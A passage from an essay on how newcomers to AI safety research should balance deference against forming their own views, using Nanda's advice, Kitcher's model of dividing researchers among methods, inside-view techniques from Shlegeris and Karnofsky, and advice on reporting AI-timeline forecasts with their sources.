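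To show how research differs from belief, Nanda imagines ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer who can't choose between them should give each a 10% chance of being right. But he thinks the newcomer would get much more done by picking one researcher at random, fully adopting their views and working on their agenda.

He gives no further figures, but a simple model shows when this works. Suppose that exactly one of the ten agendas is right and that the newcomer has ten years. It takes two years to learn an agenda, after which they produce one result a year, and results are useful only if the agenda is right. If they divide their time equally among m agendas, the right one is among them with probability m/10, and they produce 10/m − 2 results on each:

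expected useful results = (m/10) × (10/m − 2) = 1 − m/5

One agenda gives 0.8 useful results on average and two give 0.6. With five, the newcomer spends all ten years learning and produces nothing.

The advantage of committing to one agenda comes entirely from the time it takes to learn. If learning took no time, the newcomer would expect one useful result however many agendas they tried. Sampling several agendas first might also be better if a few months' work would expose the bad ones. Nanda's own three internships covered mathematical safety work, fairness and bias, and interpretability before he took a job in interpretability.

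A larger problem arises if everyone picks the same researcher. The table shows what happens when ten newcomers each spend their ten years on one agenda.

| How the newcomers choose | Average number of useful results | Chance that someone works on the right agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes a different agenda | 8 | 100% |
| Each picks at random | 8 | 65% |
| All follow the same researcher | 8 | 10% |

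Following one researcher gives a 10% chance of 80 useful results and a 90% chance of none, which averages to eight. If a handful of good results would be enough to make AI safe, getting eight for certain is much better. Nanda's advice therefore suits the field only if newcomers choose different agendas, which they won't do if they all defer to whoever is most famous.

After choosing an agenda, a newcomer can stop deferring about some decisions sooner than others. Nanda points out that researchers learn within minutes or days whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait months or years to learn whether a project was worth doing, so their judgement about experiments improves faster. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he advises beginners to rely on a mentor for their first project or two.

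### How a field should divide its researchers

The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed a similar problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), where he distinguished believing a theory from pursuing it. He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They all agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guessing and building toy models, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, and they never find the answer. Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but the group would have done better if some had used the less promising method.

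Kitcher worked out how many should do so. In one version of his model, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability:

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are N researchers and two methods, with chances p₁ and p₂, which can't both succeed. The best division is the one where an extra person would add equally to the chance of success on either method:

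p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N − n))

Solving for n gives the number who should use the first method:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/(2k)

For example, with 20 researchers, chances of 60% and 30%, and k = 0.2, the formula gives 11.7, so 12 should use the better method and eight the other.

| How researchers choose | Better method | Other method | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
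| They divide in the best way | 12 | 8 | 78.5% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 15 | 5 | 76.0% |

In the last row, everyone who uses the successful method is equally likely to win the prize. People leave the crowded method until nobody can improve their own chances by switching. These selfish researchers do almost as well as possible, and much better than people who all choose the method they consider most promising. A safety researcher who wants credit for an original idea may therefore help the field by working on something unpopular.

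Self-interest isn't always enough to make researchers switch methods. If a method needs several people before it makes progress, nobody gains by switching to it alone, and the whole community can remain stuck on another. Kitcher suggested that the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving a whole group at once. Someone who starts a new AI safety team could do the same. It would help if people joined out of deference to authority, without first being convinced that the team's agenda was the best available.

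One forum writer objected that Kitcher's scientists give up too easily on the less promising option. *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* argues that when the evidence is almost evenly balanced, people who care only about truth would suspend judgement and explore both theories. Some probably would, but curiosity alone doesn't ensure that enough of them choose each theory.

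The exact numbers depend on strong assumptions. Kitcher's prize-seekers know how likely each method is to succeed and how many people are using it, while AI safety researchers can only guess at both. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that Kitcher's model behaves quite differently if two of its key assumptions are slightly weakened, according to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of their project. In their own model, scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) argues in reply that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that dividing the work helps scientists find the truth.

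A newcomer can still learn from Kitcher to ask how many people already work on an agenda, as well as how promising it is. If 15 people in the example used the better method and three used the other, one more person would raise the chance of success by about 0.5 percentage points if they joined the better method and 3 points if they joined the other.

### Ways to build an inside view

In *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, the slides for a talk, Nanda describes forming an inside view as zooming in, or breaking a claim into smaller ones and then breaking those down too. For instance, the claim that working on AI risk is valuable becomes four claims: that AGI will probably arrive within 50 years, that it would by default want to do something catastrophic, that it would succeed, and that people can do something about it now.

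Much of this work can happen in conversation. Nanda's main technique is to paraphrase what researchers tell him:

1. Ask the researcher why, concretely, their work reduces the risk from AI.
2. Repeat the explanation in your own words and ask what is wrong or missing.
3. Correct your version and try again until the researcher accepts it.
4. Ask which claim, if it turned out to be false, would make them work on something else.

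The second step helps because people find it easier to correct an explanation than to give a complete one, and because explaining something aloud exposes vague understanding. The answer to the last question may be that no such claim exists, because the researcher chose the subject for fun or because it suited their skills. In that case, the choice gives a newcomer no evidence that the subject is important.

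Nanda also recommends an exercise that people can do alone. They open a blank document, set a timer for an hour, and write the case that AI safety is the most important problem to work on. If they run out of things to say, they go back over anything that seems confusing or doubtful and write down every counterargument they can think of.

In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), Buck Shlegeris suggests keeping track of the gaps in arguments one accepts. When he first heard about AI safety, a short argument convinced him that superintelligence would matter enormously and that nobody knew how to give it a good goal. He later saw that the argument hadn't ruled out that AI might become powerful gradually, that another technology might transform the world first, or that it might be too early for technical work to help. Ten years later, he still believed the conclusion. He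 thought he had been right to accept a heuristic argument, meaning one that is persuasive but incomplete, but that he should have noticed the gaps in it.

Shlegeris compares this to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who hasn't yet proved a step can type "sorry", and Lean will provisionally accept that step and check the rest. Shlegeris wants people to know which steps in their own reasoning they have accepted in this way. Someone might write "because Nick Bostrom says so" beside one step and still believe the conclusion, but they would then know to reconsider if they came across a good objection to Bostrom's reasoning. He adds that real beliefs usually rest on many separate arguments, so one bad step need not change the conclusion much.

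Shlegeris thought that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Ngo replied that this fails on any question where the whole community is wrong, because its longest-standing members will then be the most mistaken and nobody inside will notice. It can help if researchers list which steps of their argument they took on trust, and from whom. If those steps all trace back to the same few people, the reader can look for someone outside that circle who has examined them.

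Karnofsky goes further and occasionally tries to check nearly everything about a narrow question himself. He calls this a minimal-trust investigation (*Minimal-trust investigations*, 2021). His main example comes from the early years of the charity evaluator GiveWell, where he looked into whether insecticide-treated bednets prevent malaria. A respected review of randomised trials had found that nets saved 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected.

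Karnofsky read the whole review and many of the original studies. He found that some researchers had visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people used the nets, which charities don't do. The latest trial had ended in 2001, before longer-lasting nets arrived, and mosquitoes might since have become resistant to the insecticide. He and his colleagues therefore looked for recent data and watched charities hand out nets. Some supposed evidence was circular, because its figures for malaria cases came from a model that assumed nets reduce malaria. He concluded that the usual case for bednets held up fairly well, though he still worried about resistance.

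Such an investigation takes so much work that Karnofsky still takes about 99% of what he believes on trust, but it helps him decide whom to trust. He studies a small part of a subject in depth, looks for people who are thoughtful and open-minded about that part, and then trusts them more on the rest. A newcomer to AI safety could do this with METR's time horizons by reading how METR chose and timed its tasks, then seeing which forecasters describe the method's weaknesses accurately. This may mislead the newcomer if a forecaster understands the measurements well but has poor judgement about AI takeover, or the reverse.

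Nanda, Shlegeris and Karnofsky recommend these methods from experience, and none of them reports testing whether the methods make people's beliefs more accurate. Karnofsky says only that he has subjectively found his method to be the most useful practice for understanding the world. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Nanda's former mentor Chris Olah suggests that researchers list ideas and have a mentor rate each one, but he tells readers to take his suggestions with a grain of salt. Such ratings teach researchers to agree with the mentor, which makes their judgments more accurate only if the mentor is right.

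Participants in FRI's eight-week debate learned to summarise their opponents' positions well but hardly changed their estimates. Paraphrasing may therefore help people understand a view without helping them decide whether to accept it. To test whether these methods improve accuracy, someone could teach them to a randomly chosen half of a class of newcomers and compare both halves' forecasts of AI progress a year later. Nanda tries hard to form his own views but defers a lot when he makes big decisions, because he expects deferring to be more accurate.

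### Telling others what one believes

In 2022, before publishing his survey of whom people trust, Clarke wrote *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. He suspected that everyone was updating on everyone else's forecasts when all the knowledge behind them might come from about ten people. He asked people to name their source when they give a forecast they haven't worked out themselves, as Benson-Tilsen later wished he had done about decision theory. Clarke also suggested asking others how they arrived at their forecasts.

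He offered some sample answers. One person might say they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. Another might say they spent 30 minutes putting their own numbers into her model and got a median of 2030, but don't know whether they accept its assumptions. A third might admit that they have no view and don't know whom to trust. A listener would learn much more from any of these answers than from a date alone.

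One commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI was about to reach some milestone, on the grounds that many smart people they trusted thought so. When the commenter questioned a couple of them further, the claim turned out to come from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was right, and AI reached the milestone about a year later, but the people repeating his claim had added almost no evidence for it.

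People may not know that they are deferring. Another commenter pointed out that someone who hears a forecast with technical reasons may believe the reasons persuaded them, when they actually trusted the speaker. The listener may also never have heard the counterarguments. Clarke replied elsewhere in the discussion that accepting an argument because it is persuasive isn't deference. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the person's forecast would change if one of the reasons turned out to be false. If it wouldn't, they were probably relying on the speaker.

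Some researchers report views close to their independent impressions. In a comment on Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He said in a footnote that he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to his view before deference, to avoid causing deference cascades. His forecast after deference is a little more spread out, with a later median. He considered the difference small and found the two views hard to separate, since he had formed his own by talking to many people.

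Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, the safety organisation where he works. She thinks they understand the main arguments as well as she does and have more hands-on experience with the newest systems. In 2022, forum users named her more often than anyone else as someone they deferred to on timelines, so some of them may now be following Greenblatt without realising it.

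Independent impressions are less useful to someone who needs an all-things-considered view to act on. A funder who hears only that Greenblatt expects a 50% chance within five years doesn't learn how much he would change that estimate after listening to people who disagree.

Researchers can report two estimates, one from their own analysis and one that takes colleagues' views into account. Suppose three researchers independently arrive at 50%, 20% and 20%. If each moves halfway towards the average of the other two, they report 35%, 27.5% and 27.5%. The average stays at 30%, but the range shrinks from 30 percentage points to 7.5, so an outsider would think they had reached similar conclusions separately. The first researcher could prevent this by saying, "My own analysis gives 50%, but I would plan on 35% because two colleagues are much less confident."

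Joint publications also need to state whose views they represent. One co-author of *AI 2027* explained that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, not a compromise, because the group preferred to give one person the final say. The year 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but by publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The others considered 2027 plausible enough to help with the scenario, but their names on it didn't mean that each of them was predicting that year.

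Most audiences would find two probabilities and a list of sources too much. A commenter on Ord's essay said that even a simple range seemed vague and unhelpful to friends who don't think in statistics. Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040, which gives a range and makes clear that it comes from other people.
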